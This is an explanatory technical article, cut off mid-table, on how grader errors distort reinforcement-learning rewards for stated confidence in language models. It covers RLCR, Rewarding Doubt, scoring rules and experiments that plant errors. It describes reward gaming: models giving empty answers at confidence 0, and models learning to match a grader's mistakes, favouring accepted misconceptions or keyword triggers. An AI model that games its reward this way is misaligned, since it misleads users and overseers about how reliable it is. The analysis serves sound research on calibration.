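# Grader error and label noise in confidence training for language models

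## How a correctness label becomes a confidence reward

A language model that answers a question can also state how likely its answer is to be right, as in "Canberra, 90%". This number is the model's stated confidence, written q below. Users can check the doubtful answers and spend less time on the others, but most models put the number too high. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, gives the example of a model that claims to be 95 percent sure and is right half the time. Its users get no signal to seek a second opinion. In the article, MIT doctoral student Mehul Damani attributes this overconfidence to ordinary training, under which a model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

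Ordinary training here means reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each question, a program assigns each answer a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes high-reward outputs more likely. Where a question has a known answer, the reward is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. This reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a careful derivation, or a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. Confidence training makes the reward depend on q as well. This requires a grader to decide whether each answer is correct. Its verdict is the correctness label, c, which is 1 or 0. Graders make mistakes, so it matters where the label enters the reward calculation.

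### Measuring stated confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence should be correct. Suppose a model states 0.9 for five answers and gets three right, then states 0.4 for another five and gets two right. It is calibrated at 0.4, since two out of five is 40%, but overconfident at 0.9, where only 60% of its answers are correct.

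Expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. In the example, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, each for half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Zero is the best possible value.

AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. Five of the ten answers are correct and five are incorrect, which makes 25 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.6.

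The same confidences can have a perfect ECE and a poor AUROC. If the model had stated 0.5 for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0, since half of the answers are correct. But its AUROC would be only 0.5, because identical confidences are useless for deciding which answers to check. For this reason, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rewarding Doubt* against relying on ECE alone.

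### Proper scoring rules

Neither measure works well as a reward for a single answer, because both describe a whole collection. A scoring rule fills the gap: it scores one confidence statement against one outcome. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference (q − c)², where lower is better. Let p be the true probability of correctness, that is, how likely the answer is to be right given what the model can tell. (The answer, once written, simply is right or wrong; p expresses the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information.) For the moment, suppose that the label is always right. The expected Brier score is then

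p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while 0.5 gives 0.25 and full certainty gives 0.30. A score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the real one is a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between q and c, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 for full certainty, so training on it would push the model towards overconfidence.

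The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for an incorrect one, with higher values better. The main difference from the Brier score is that the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a reward from the Brier score and called the method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model reads a question, reasons in writing, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and ends with a number between 0 and 1. The grader compares the answer with the reference answer, which is the one stored in the dataset, and returns c. Apart from a further reward for keeping to the format, the model receives

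R = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 at confidence 0.9 and 0.19 at confidence 0.1. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at confidence 0.9 and −0.01 at confidence 0.1.

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the probability that the answer is correct. And among answers that carry their true probability, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Both results can be read off the expected reward, which simplifies to

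p² − (q − p)².

This is largest at q = p, where it equals p², and p² grows with p. A model therefore cannot gain by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it a confidence of 0.

Such deliberate failure is a practical concern. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the whole output by the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which are perfectly calibrated in a sense. The weight of the Brier penalty also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, doubled it, so a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average. That is negative whenever p is below one half, while a sure failure at confidence 0 earns 0. A small Qwen model that they trained this way on question answering got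 23% of medium-difficulty questions and 10% of hard ones right, compared with 43% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone.

The RLCR formula has a second derivation, which suggests how the stated confidence can be used. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence reaches some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, so abstaining earns more when the user tolerates less risk. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the reward for a stated confidence q is 2q − q² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong, which is the RLCR reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) still starts from this combination of the correctness reward and the Brier score, and uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final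 answer.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would see cases where it should be unsure. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, ECE was 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69 with RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness alone).

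A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has an ECE of exactly 0.37 and an AUROC of exactly 0.50. The correctness-trained model, whose ECE was 0.37, behaved much like this. Almost all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, so they contained practically no information about which answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, an easier multiple-choice set where it got about 91% right, the same habit produced an ECE of 0.09, which looked like good calibration, while RLCR's ECE was 0.30. AUROC is the better measure there, at 0.50 for the correctness-trained model and 0.73 for RLCR.

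### Rewarding Doubt: a logarithmic score with the answer held fixed

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score as the entire reward, with no bonus for correctness. If the model could still change its answers, this reward would encourage the same deliberate failures. Adding a bonus would not reliably prevent them, because Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus outweighs a logarithmic penalty in every case.

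*Rewarding Doubt* solves this by leaving the answer out of the training. The model first generates an answer, which is added to the question as fixed input. It then separately generates a confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number is rewarded. If q is the confidence rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the reward is log q if c = 1 and log(1 − q) if c = 0. The derivative of the expected reward is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p, so the best q is again p. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method keeps q between 0.001 and 0.999, which has little effect on the optimum.

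Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on trivia questions from TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.3459 to 0.0226 and AUROC rose from 0.5858 to 0.8592, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Like the RLCR figures, these measure trained confidence itself.

### Where the label comes from

The correctness label c comes from one of three kinds of grader. A matching rule compares the wording of an answer with that of the reference answer. A checking program tests whether the two expressions are equivalent, so it can accept 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. An LLM judge is a language model that is given the answer, often along with the reference answer, and returns a verdict.

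Graders can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that it marks wrong. The false positive rate, ρ+, is a fraction of the wrong answers, and the false negative rate, ρ−, is a fraction of the correct ones. If a grader accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers, ρ+ is 0.05; if it rejects 20 of 100 correct answers, ρ− is 0.20.

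| Method | Grader in training | Grader in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Exact string match on HotpotQA; the program math-verify on mathematics | The same on those tasks; an LLM judge on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA |
| Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Word-overlap F1 above 0.5 on TriviaQA | The same on TriviaQA; exact string match on multiple-choice questions |

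Exact string match is the strictest rule in the table, and word-overlap F1 is looser. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count an answer as correct if its highest F1 score against any accepted answer exceeds 0.5.

One of the sample outputs in *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows how much the choice of matching rule can change the reward. The question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the RLCR model answers "French" with confidence 0.4. Most people would probably accept that answer. An exact-match rule rejects it, so c = 0 and the RLCR reward would be −0.16. Under the word-overlap rule, with the hyphenated term counted as one word, all of the answer's words and half of the reference's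 words match. F1 is then 0.67, c becomes 1, and the same answer with the same confidence would earn 0.64. How often matching rules make such errors would have to be measured, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a related problem in mathematics, where errors by the checking program could destabilise training. It therefore kept only problems with numerical answers, to make verification nearly perfect.

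In some other recipes, language models supply the training labels. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains on HotpotQA with a version of the Brier score, but uses GPT-4o to decide which answers are correct. Two models can therefore learn confidence from the same questions and the same type of score, but with labels based on different standards of correctness.

Measuring calibration also requires a grader. In the RLCR experiments, exact string match produced both the training labels on HotpotQA and the labels behind the ECE of 0.03. On TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA, the grader was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and replied yes or no. RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 across these four sets and two sets of mathematics problems, none of which were used in the HotpotQA training. The rise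 from 0.03 probably has more to do with the unfamiliar kinds of question than with the change of grader, since ECE was only 0.06 on TriviaQA, where the LLM did the grading, and about 0.2 on both mathematics sets, where a checking program did.

### What the guarantees cover

Both optimality proofs are sound, but neither requires the correctness label to be accurate. Damani and colleagues state theirs for "an arbitrary binary correctness signal". If a grader set c = 1 whenever an answer had an even number of letters, the theorem would still hold, and the best stated confidence would be the probability that the answer has an even number of letters. *Rewarding Doubt* likewise defines calibration through a judging function, which must return 1 for a share x of the answers with stated confidence x.

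Tan and colleagues make this structure explicit by splitting the reward into two functions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, with a separate evaluator that decides which applies. Their theorems concern the reward functions. They discuss the evaluator's reliability as a limitation, noting that evaluation noise may carry over into the confidence estimates.

Both rewards therefore favour a confidence equal to the acceptance probability, s, which is the chance that the grader will mark the answer correct given the information available to the model. This equals p if the grader never errs, but generally differs from it otherwise. The headline results would not reveal the difference. The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA measures agreement with exact string match, and the ECE of 0.0226 on TriviaQA measures agreement with a word-overlap threshold. Each is the same rule that supplied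 the training labels, so a model that had learned to predict its grader's mistakes perfectly would score just as well.

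## What a confidence reward teaches when labels are wrong

How much harm it does to train towards s depends on how far s lies from p, and that distance follows from the grader's error rates. A grader can accept an answer for two reasons. With probability p the answer is correct, and the grader accepts it unless it makes a false negative. With probability 1 − p the answer is wrong, and the grader accepts it only if it makes a false positive. Adding the two cases gives

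s = (1 − ρ−)p + ρ+(1 − p) = ρ+ + J·p, with J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this formula for any binary label recorded with errors. The reward is highest at q = s, so a model that has fully learned to maximize it states q = ρ+ + J·p. That last step is algebra, not an experimental finding.

### Constant error rates

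A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones has ρ+ = 0.05, ρ− = 0.15 and J = 0.8. An answer with a true probability p = 0.9 of being correct then has an acceptance probability s = 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77, and one with p = 0.1 has s = 0.13. The reward therefore teaches the model to understate its confidence in answers that are probably correct and to overstate it slightly in answers that are probably wrong.

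The point where the two effects cancel is ρ+/(ρ+ + ρ−), here 0.25. Rearranging the formula shows how strong the pull is:

s − p = (ρ+ + ρ−)(0.25 − p).

Every confidence moves a fifth of the way towards 0.25, because the two error rates sum to 0.2. If the grader's only errors are rejecting correct answers, all confidences move towards 0, and if its only errors are accepting wrong answers, they move towards 1. With the rates in the example, stated confidence always stays between 0.05 and 0.85. A user who asked to see only answers with at least 0.9 confidence would see none, however well the model knew the subject.

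When a grader rejects some correct answers, the logarithmic score penalizes a model more for stating the true probability than the Brier score does. Suppose the model knows an answer for certain, but the grader accepts it only 85% of the time. If the model states 0.999 instead of 0.85, its expected Brier penalty rises from 0.128 to 0.150, and its expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.42 to 1.04. With such a grader, a logarithmic reward therefore probably discourages justified certainty more strongly.

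Constant rates leave the order of the answers alone. The difference between two acceptance probabilities is J times the difference between the true probabilities, so for J above 0 the answer with the higher p also has the higher s. A user who checks the least confident tenth of the answers would check the same ones as before. One can also recover the true probability by solving for p:

p = (s − ρ+)/J.

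For s = 0.77 this gives 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, as it should. The calculation depends on accurate error rates. Using 0.25 for ρ− would give 0.72/0.7 = 1.03, which is not a probability. Dividing by a small J also magnifies any error in the stated confidence. At J = 0 the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so s equals ρ+ for every answer and the probability of being correct cannot be recovered from it. When J is negative, answers that are more likely to be correct have a lower s.

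### Random and systematic errors

Real graders seldom have the same pair of error rates for everything they grade. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grader error, nearly all about training for accuracy, and divide the errors into two types. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the question or response except whether the answer is actually correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property, such as the answer's format or the presence of a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

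Grader errors are "random" here if the model cannot predict where they will fall. This can be true even of a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, as an exact-match rule does. If a grader rejects 15% of correct answers for reasons unrelated to anything in the question or the answer, the best the model can do is lower all its confidences by the average amount. If it mostly rejects answers with units attached, the model can learn to state less confidence whenever it writes a unit.

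Menon and colleagues' formula still holds when each answer has its own error rates, ρ+ and ρ−.

In the first case, the model and an LLM judge share a popular misconception. Given everything the model can tell, its answer has only a 0.1 chance of being right (p = 0.1). But the judge accepts such answers 80% of the time when they are wrong (ρ+ = 0.8) and rejects them 5% of the time when they are right (ρ− = 0.05). The judge therefore accepts the answer with probability 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.815.

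In the second case, the answer is very probably correct but awkwardly formatted. The grader never accepts a wrong answer of this type, but it rejects 40% of the correct ones. With p = 0.95, ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.4, the grader accepts the answer with probability 0.57.

A perfectly trained model would therefore state 0.815 for the answer that is probably wrong and 0.57 for the one that is almost certainly right. A user who checked only the less confident answer would check the one less likely to be wrong. More training data would not help, since the model already states the confidences that maximize its expected reward.

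Less extreme cases can also produce a reversal. Suppose that false positives and false negatives are equally common on each question, at 5% for simple questions and 30% for complicated ones. An answer with p = 0.9 to a complicated question then has s = 0.66, while one with p = 0.8 to a simple question has s = 0.77. Menon and colleagues show that when the two rates are equal, an answer that is more likely right than wrong keeps an acceptance probability above one half. Every other threshold shifts. For instance, a true probability of 0.9 corresponds to a stated confidence of 0.82 with a 10% error rate in both directions, and to 0.66 with a 30% rate.

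Menon and colleagues prove that variable error rates still preserve the whole order if they meet two conditions. First, the false positive and false negative rates must both be highest for answers whose true probability p is near one half and fall off towards either end, as one might expect from human annotators who find borderline cases hardest. Second, the false negative rate minus the false positive rate must not increase as p rises. The two cases above violate the second condition, because this difference is −0.75 for the misconception at p = 0.1 and +0.4 for the awkward format at p = 0.95. There is no reason to expect the condition to hold for matching rules or LLM judges, because an answer's format has little to do with how hard the question was.

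Undoing the shift also becomes much harder. A stated confidence of 0.57 could come from an awkwardly formatted answer with p = 0.95, from an answer with p = 0.65 under the constant rates of the earlier example, or from one with p = 0.57 under a perfect grader. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable performance of classifiers from corrupted probability labels, notes that recovering the individual probabilities requires additional structure when corruption can depend on the individual case in any way. For confidence training, that would have to mean knowing how the grader's error rates vary with the question and the answer.

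### Why accuracy training tolerates random errors

Much of the literature on faulty graders suggests that random errors do fairly little harm when a model is trained for accuracy, where the reward is c itself. That finding does not carry over to training for confidence.

The usual training method in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely, and how strongly.

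With the constant rates from before, a correct response earns 0.85 on average and an incorrect one 0.05. If half of the group is correct, the average reward is 0.45, and subtracting it gives correct responses an expected advantage of +0.4 and incorrect ones −0.4. A perfect grader would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the noisy update is smaller but still points in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi explain that the group baseline removes ρ+, which correct and incorrect responses share, and that noise multiplies the remaining signal by J.

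Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where this leads. In their simplified mathematical model of GRPO, the gap in expected advantage between good and bad responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. As long as J is above 0, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero, and grader error affects only how long this takes. At J = 0 there is no systematic learning, and below 0 accuracy falls. The survey by Gupta and Joshi broadly supports the picture for random errors, although they also find losses in final accuracy when training stops after a fixed budget or when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. (Experiments with deliberately injected errors test both claims.)

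When the same group method trains a stated confidence, grader errors still affect which confidence earns the best reward. Suppose two responses give the same answer, which is correct with probability p = 0.9 but marked correct with probability s = 0.77. One states a confidence q of 0.9 and the other 0.77. The expected Brier penalty is (q − s)² + s(1 − s), or 0.194 for the first response and 0.177 for the second. Subtracting the group average from both penalties leaves the 0.017 difference in favour of 0.77 unchanged. The subtraction removes what the responses have in common, but the error rates also affect s in the squared term, so they still determine which q is best.

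Accuracy training only needs correct responses to earn more reward than incorrect ones, and shrinking all the reward differences by a positive factor doesn't change which response is better. Confidence training needs the label to be 1 as often as the answers are correct. A random error that only slows accuracy training therefore gives confidence training the wrong target, and longer training brings the model closer to that target.

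In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the point about subtraction. They train a language model to forecast events, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. They show that subtracting the group average leaves the optimal probability unchanged and multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. Their proof takes the outcome as given, so if the outcome is a grader's verdict, the optimum stays at s.

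Dividing by the standard deviation, however, moves the optimum unless the score varies equally under every possible outcome, as Ye and colleagues show. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already shown that the effect can be large for yes-or-no outcomes. They built a minimal model that predicts a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for questions from 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" outcomes, and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. Under standard GRPO, the predictions went to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below. ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-perturbation experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

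The cause is a feedback loop. Once most predictions for a question lie well above one half, their scores differ a lot when the outcome is "no" and only a little when it is "yes". Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalties for surprising outcomes more than the rewards for expected ones, which makes even higher predictions look better.

These experiments test predictions of random events, not a model's confidence in its own answers. They matter here because random grader errors make the verdict on an answer random too. In the example, 15% of the time the grader rejects an answer that is certainly right. If confidence training caused the same drift to the extremes, the dividing line would be s = 0.5, or p = 0.5625, so an answer with a 55% chance of being right would end up with a confidence near 0. Damani and colleagues leave out the division in RLCR, which avoids this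 distortion but not the shift from p to s.

### How joint training changes the answers

So far the answer has been given and only its confidence has changed, but RLCR trains both together. With a faulty grader, s takes the place of p in its expected reward, which becomes

s² − (q − s)².

At q = s, this equals s². The expression follows from the RLCR formula, but the proof by Damani and colleagues already implies that the model should choose the answer most likely to be accepted.

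When grader errors are random, the better answer still earns the higher reward, but by a smaller margin. An answer with p = 0.9 earns 0.593 and one with p = 0.1 earns 0.017, compared with 0.81 and 0.01 under a perfect grader.

When the grader's errors are systematic, the correct answer may earn less reward than a wrong one. Suppose a misconception and the correct answer are two possible answers to the same question, with true probabilities of being right of 0.1 and 0.9. The grader accepts the misconception with probability 0.815, as before, and the correct answer in its awkward format with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the model states the confidence that maximizes its expected reward for each answer, the misconception earns 0.66 and the correct answer 0.29. The reward therefore trains the model to give the wrong answer more often, with a confidence of 0.815.

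A reward for correctness alone would make the same choice, because its expected value is s, the expected value under RLCR is s², and both rank answers in the same order. The gap between two answers is s₁ − s₂ under the correctness reward and (s₁ − s₂)(s₁ + s₂) under RLCR. Adding the confidence term therefore strengthens the preference for the answer the grader is more likely to accept when the two acceptance probabilities sum to more than 1, as in the example, where they sum to 1.355. It weakens that preference when they sum to less than 1. Joint training thus adds to the pressure towards misconceptions that a judge readily accepts.

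Training confidence on fixed answers, as *Rewarding Doubt* does, prevents this. The model would still learn to state 0.815 for the misconception, but the confidence reward would not make it give that answer more often. This protection covers only the confidence stage. For comparison with RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether another model's answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the classifiers had an ECE of 0.07 or 0.09, depending on the loss function, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The answers were fixed, but they came from a model that had just been trained by reinforcement learning with exact string match as the reward, so any preference for answers that this rule accepts was already in place.

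*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) introduces CREDO, a more recent method that lies between the two. It reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and fits it to the outcomes by regression, while reinforcement learning with a correctness reward trains the answer. If the regression minimises a proper score such as the squared error, its target is again s. When training the answer, CREDO also gives more weight to cases where confidence and outcome disagree, on the grounds that a confident mistake or an unexpected success is more informative. If the grader is faulty, some of these disagreements are grading errors. A correct answer that the model was sure of would get more weight if the grader rejected it than if the grader accepted it, so the weighting may well amplify false negatives on the questions the model knows best.

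### Why the same grader does not reveal the fault

When the training grader also supplies the evaluation labels, the effect on ECE follows from the formula for s. Penso points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025) that label errors change the measured accuracy of each group of answers but not its average confidence. With constant error rates, a group with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of about ρ+ + J·A.

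A model that states s therefore has a measured ECE of 0, while one that states the true probability p looks miscalibrated.

Penso found an effect of the expected size in image classifiers. He used temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a classifier's probabilities with a single parameter fitted on held-out labels. When 20% of those labels were wrong, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of a small network on chest X-rays from 1.92% to 11.90%, measured against clean labels. The network was right 65.8% of the time, and for that accuracy the formula predicts a fall in confidence of between 12 and 13 percentage points. A version of the method that allowed for the label errors reduced the calibration error to 1.45%. The fitted confidence followed the faulty labels, although this was temperature scaling of a classifier rather than reinforcement learning of a language model.

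AUROC behaves differently, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Its measured value is the chance that a random accepted answer has higher confidence than a random rejected one. Let PPV be the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and NPV the share of rejected answers that are really incorrect. (The abbreviations stand for positive and negative predictive value.) Picking one accepted and one rejected answer leads to four possible cases:

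- The grader judged both rightly, with probability PPV × NPV. The accepted answer has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the true AUROC.
- It judged both wrongly, with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV). The chance is then 1 minus the true AUROC.
- Both answers are really correct, with probability PPV(1 − NPV), and the chance is one half.
- Both are really incorrect, with probability (1 − PPV)NPV, and the chance is again one half.

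This assumes that the errors are random, so that the verdict is unrelated to the confidence once the true correctness is fixed. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

measured AUROC − ½ = (PPV + NPV − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum of the four cases in full. The short form is a special case of a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019), with the loss function translated into AUROC. Random errors therefore pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5, which makes confidence scores look less useful than they are.

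The size of the reduction depends on both the grader and the share of answers that are correct. With the same error rates of 0.05 and 0.15 and a true AUROC of 0.80, if the model gets 60% of the questions right, PPV is 0.96, NPV is 0.81, and the measured AUROC is 0.73. On an easier set where it gets 90% right, most of the rejected answers are false negatives, so NPV falls to 0.41 and the measured AUROC falls to 0.62.

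Santilli and colleagues show that random errors leave the ranking of confidence methods intact, since PPV and NPV are the same for every method. That is true when all the methods score the same answers, as in their experiments. Two separately trained models give different answers and may differ in accuracy, so label errors may also reduce their scores by different amounts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises a similar concern about using LLM judges to measure accuracy, because a correction for the judge's errors may not hold equally well for both models in a comparison.

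Santilli and colleagues show that systematic grader errors make the measured AUROC too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers to which the method gives high confidence, and too low in the opposite case. In their evaluations, grader errors were linked to confidence because answer length affected both some of the graders and some of the confidence scores. Confidence training creates such a link by design, since a model that has learned s has high confidence exactly where the grader is likely to accept.

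The table applies the formulas to two invented test sets. In the first, half of the answers have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, and the grader makes random errors at the usual rates. In the second, half are misconceptions and half are correct answers in an awkward format, with the numbers from the two cases above. For each set, the table compares a model that outputs s as its confidence with one that outputs p.

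| Errors in the test set | Stated confidences | ECE, same grader | ECE, true labels | AUROC, same grader | AUROC, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, model states s | 0.77 and 0.13 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Random, model states p | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Systematic, model states s | 0.815 and 0.57 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Systematic, model states p | 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

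With random errors, the worse model gets the better ECE under the grader's labels, but only by 0.08, and both models have the same AUROC. With systematic errors, the model whose confidence is almost perfectly backwards scores better on both measures. Its AUROC of 0.64 would look respectable for a difficult dataset.

Real test sets contain mostly ordinary answers, so the damage would normally be much smaller than in the last two rows. But ECE and AUROC can't show how large it is when the labels come from the training grader. Measuring the damage requires labels with different errors, such as careful human judgements on a sample of the answers. A second LLM judge would help with the awkward format if it read formats more flexibly, but it would still accept most of the same wrong answers if it shared the misconception.

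## Experiments that plant grader errors on purpose

The formula s = ρ+ + J·p is algebra, and testing it requires knowing which answers the grader got wrong. Nobody knows this for every answer with a real grader, so experimenters start from labels they trust, corrupt a chosen share of them, train a model on the altered set and evaluate it against the trusted labels.

The most direct test would be to corrupt the labels used in RLCR or another reinforcement-learning reward for confidence. Searches of arXiv up to early December 2026 found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The available evidence comes from models trained for accuracy, from a classifier trained on corrupted labels, and from methods that use corrupted labels to choose a confidence threshold.

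### Random errors in accuracy training

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that the sign of J determines whether a model improves. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs and added random errors to the grader's verdicts, so that J took values on both sides of 0. Accuracy on held-out problems, the only outcome they measured, rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

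Their theory also predicts that when J is above 0, errors change how fast the model learns but not its end point. Two passes through the data were too few to confirm this. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 20.8% with clean verdicts. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

The difference between the last two figures fits a formula from Rad and colleagues, in which the gap in advantage between good and bad responses equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model gets 15% of its programs right. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.6, the grader accepts 14.5% of all programs, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the gap is 0.85. Swapping the two rates raises the share of accepted programs to 64.5% and the standard deviation to 0.48, so the gap shrinks to 0.63. At equal J, false positives therefore slow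 a weak model's learning more than false negatives do.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after GRPO training without planted errors, 47.8% with a false negative rate of 10%, and 46.8% with a false positive rate of 10%. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

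Much larger error rates can leave accuracy nearly intact. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is 0, no learning occurred. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee success in practice.

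The 40% flips would do much more damage with a confidence reward. Both error rates would be 0.4, so s = 0.4 + 0.2p, and a model that maximized its reward would only state confidences between 0.4 and 0.6. The flips that lowered accuracy by four points would shrink the range of stated confidences by four fifths.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied how the flips were grouped in code training with unit tests. It flipped single test results, all results for one program, one test's results for every program in a group, or all results in the group. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The target of a confidence reward does not depend on this grouping. If 15% of binary verdicts flip, s is 0.15 + 0.7p however the flips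 are grouped.

All these flips are random, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* draws new ones each time a question repeats. The paper states that such flips do not model a grader's persistent blind spots. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) plant more persistent errors by using models' own wrong answers as reference answers, and they differ on how much this lowers accuracy.

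### Systematic errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors as well as random ones. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task that a program can check without error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B against corrupted versions of this checker and used the intact version to measure real accuracy. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, using four responses to each of 64 new questions per step.

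They studied five error patterns:

- **Random errors.** The checker accepts 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejects 20% or 50% of correct ones.
- **False negatives from format.** It rejects correct answers if the output contains the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. Another version rejects them if the code is missing.
- **False negatives from language.** It rejects correct answers written in English.
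- **False positives for near misses.** It accepts wrong answers whose relative error is below a threshold, either 10% or 100%.
- **False positives from a keyword.** It accepts any output that contains a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions with 16 attempts each. The last column is calculated rather than measured, by applying the formula for s to Qwen's final accuracy. It gives the average confidence that a fully trained confidence reward would favour. For the systematic errors, the calculation assumes the model has learned to avoid the false negatives or to trigger the false positives every time.

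| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Average s for Qwen (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | 0.86 |
| Random, 50% of wrong answers accepted | 82.2% | 87.4% | 0.91 |
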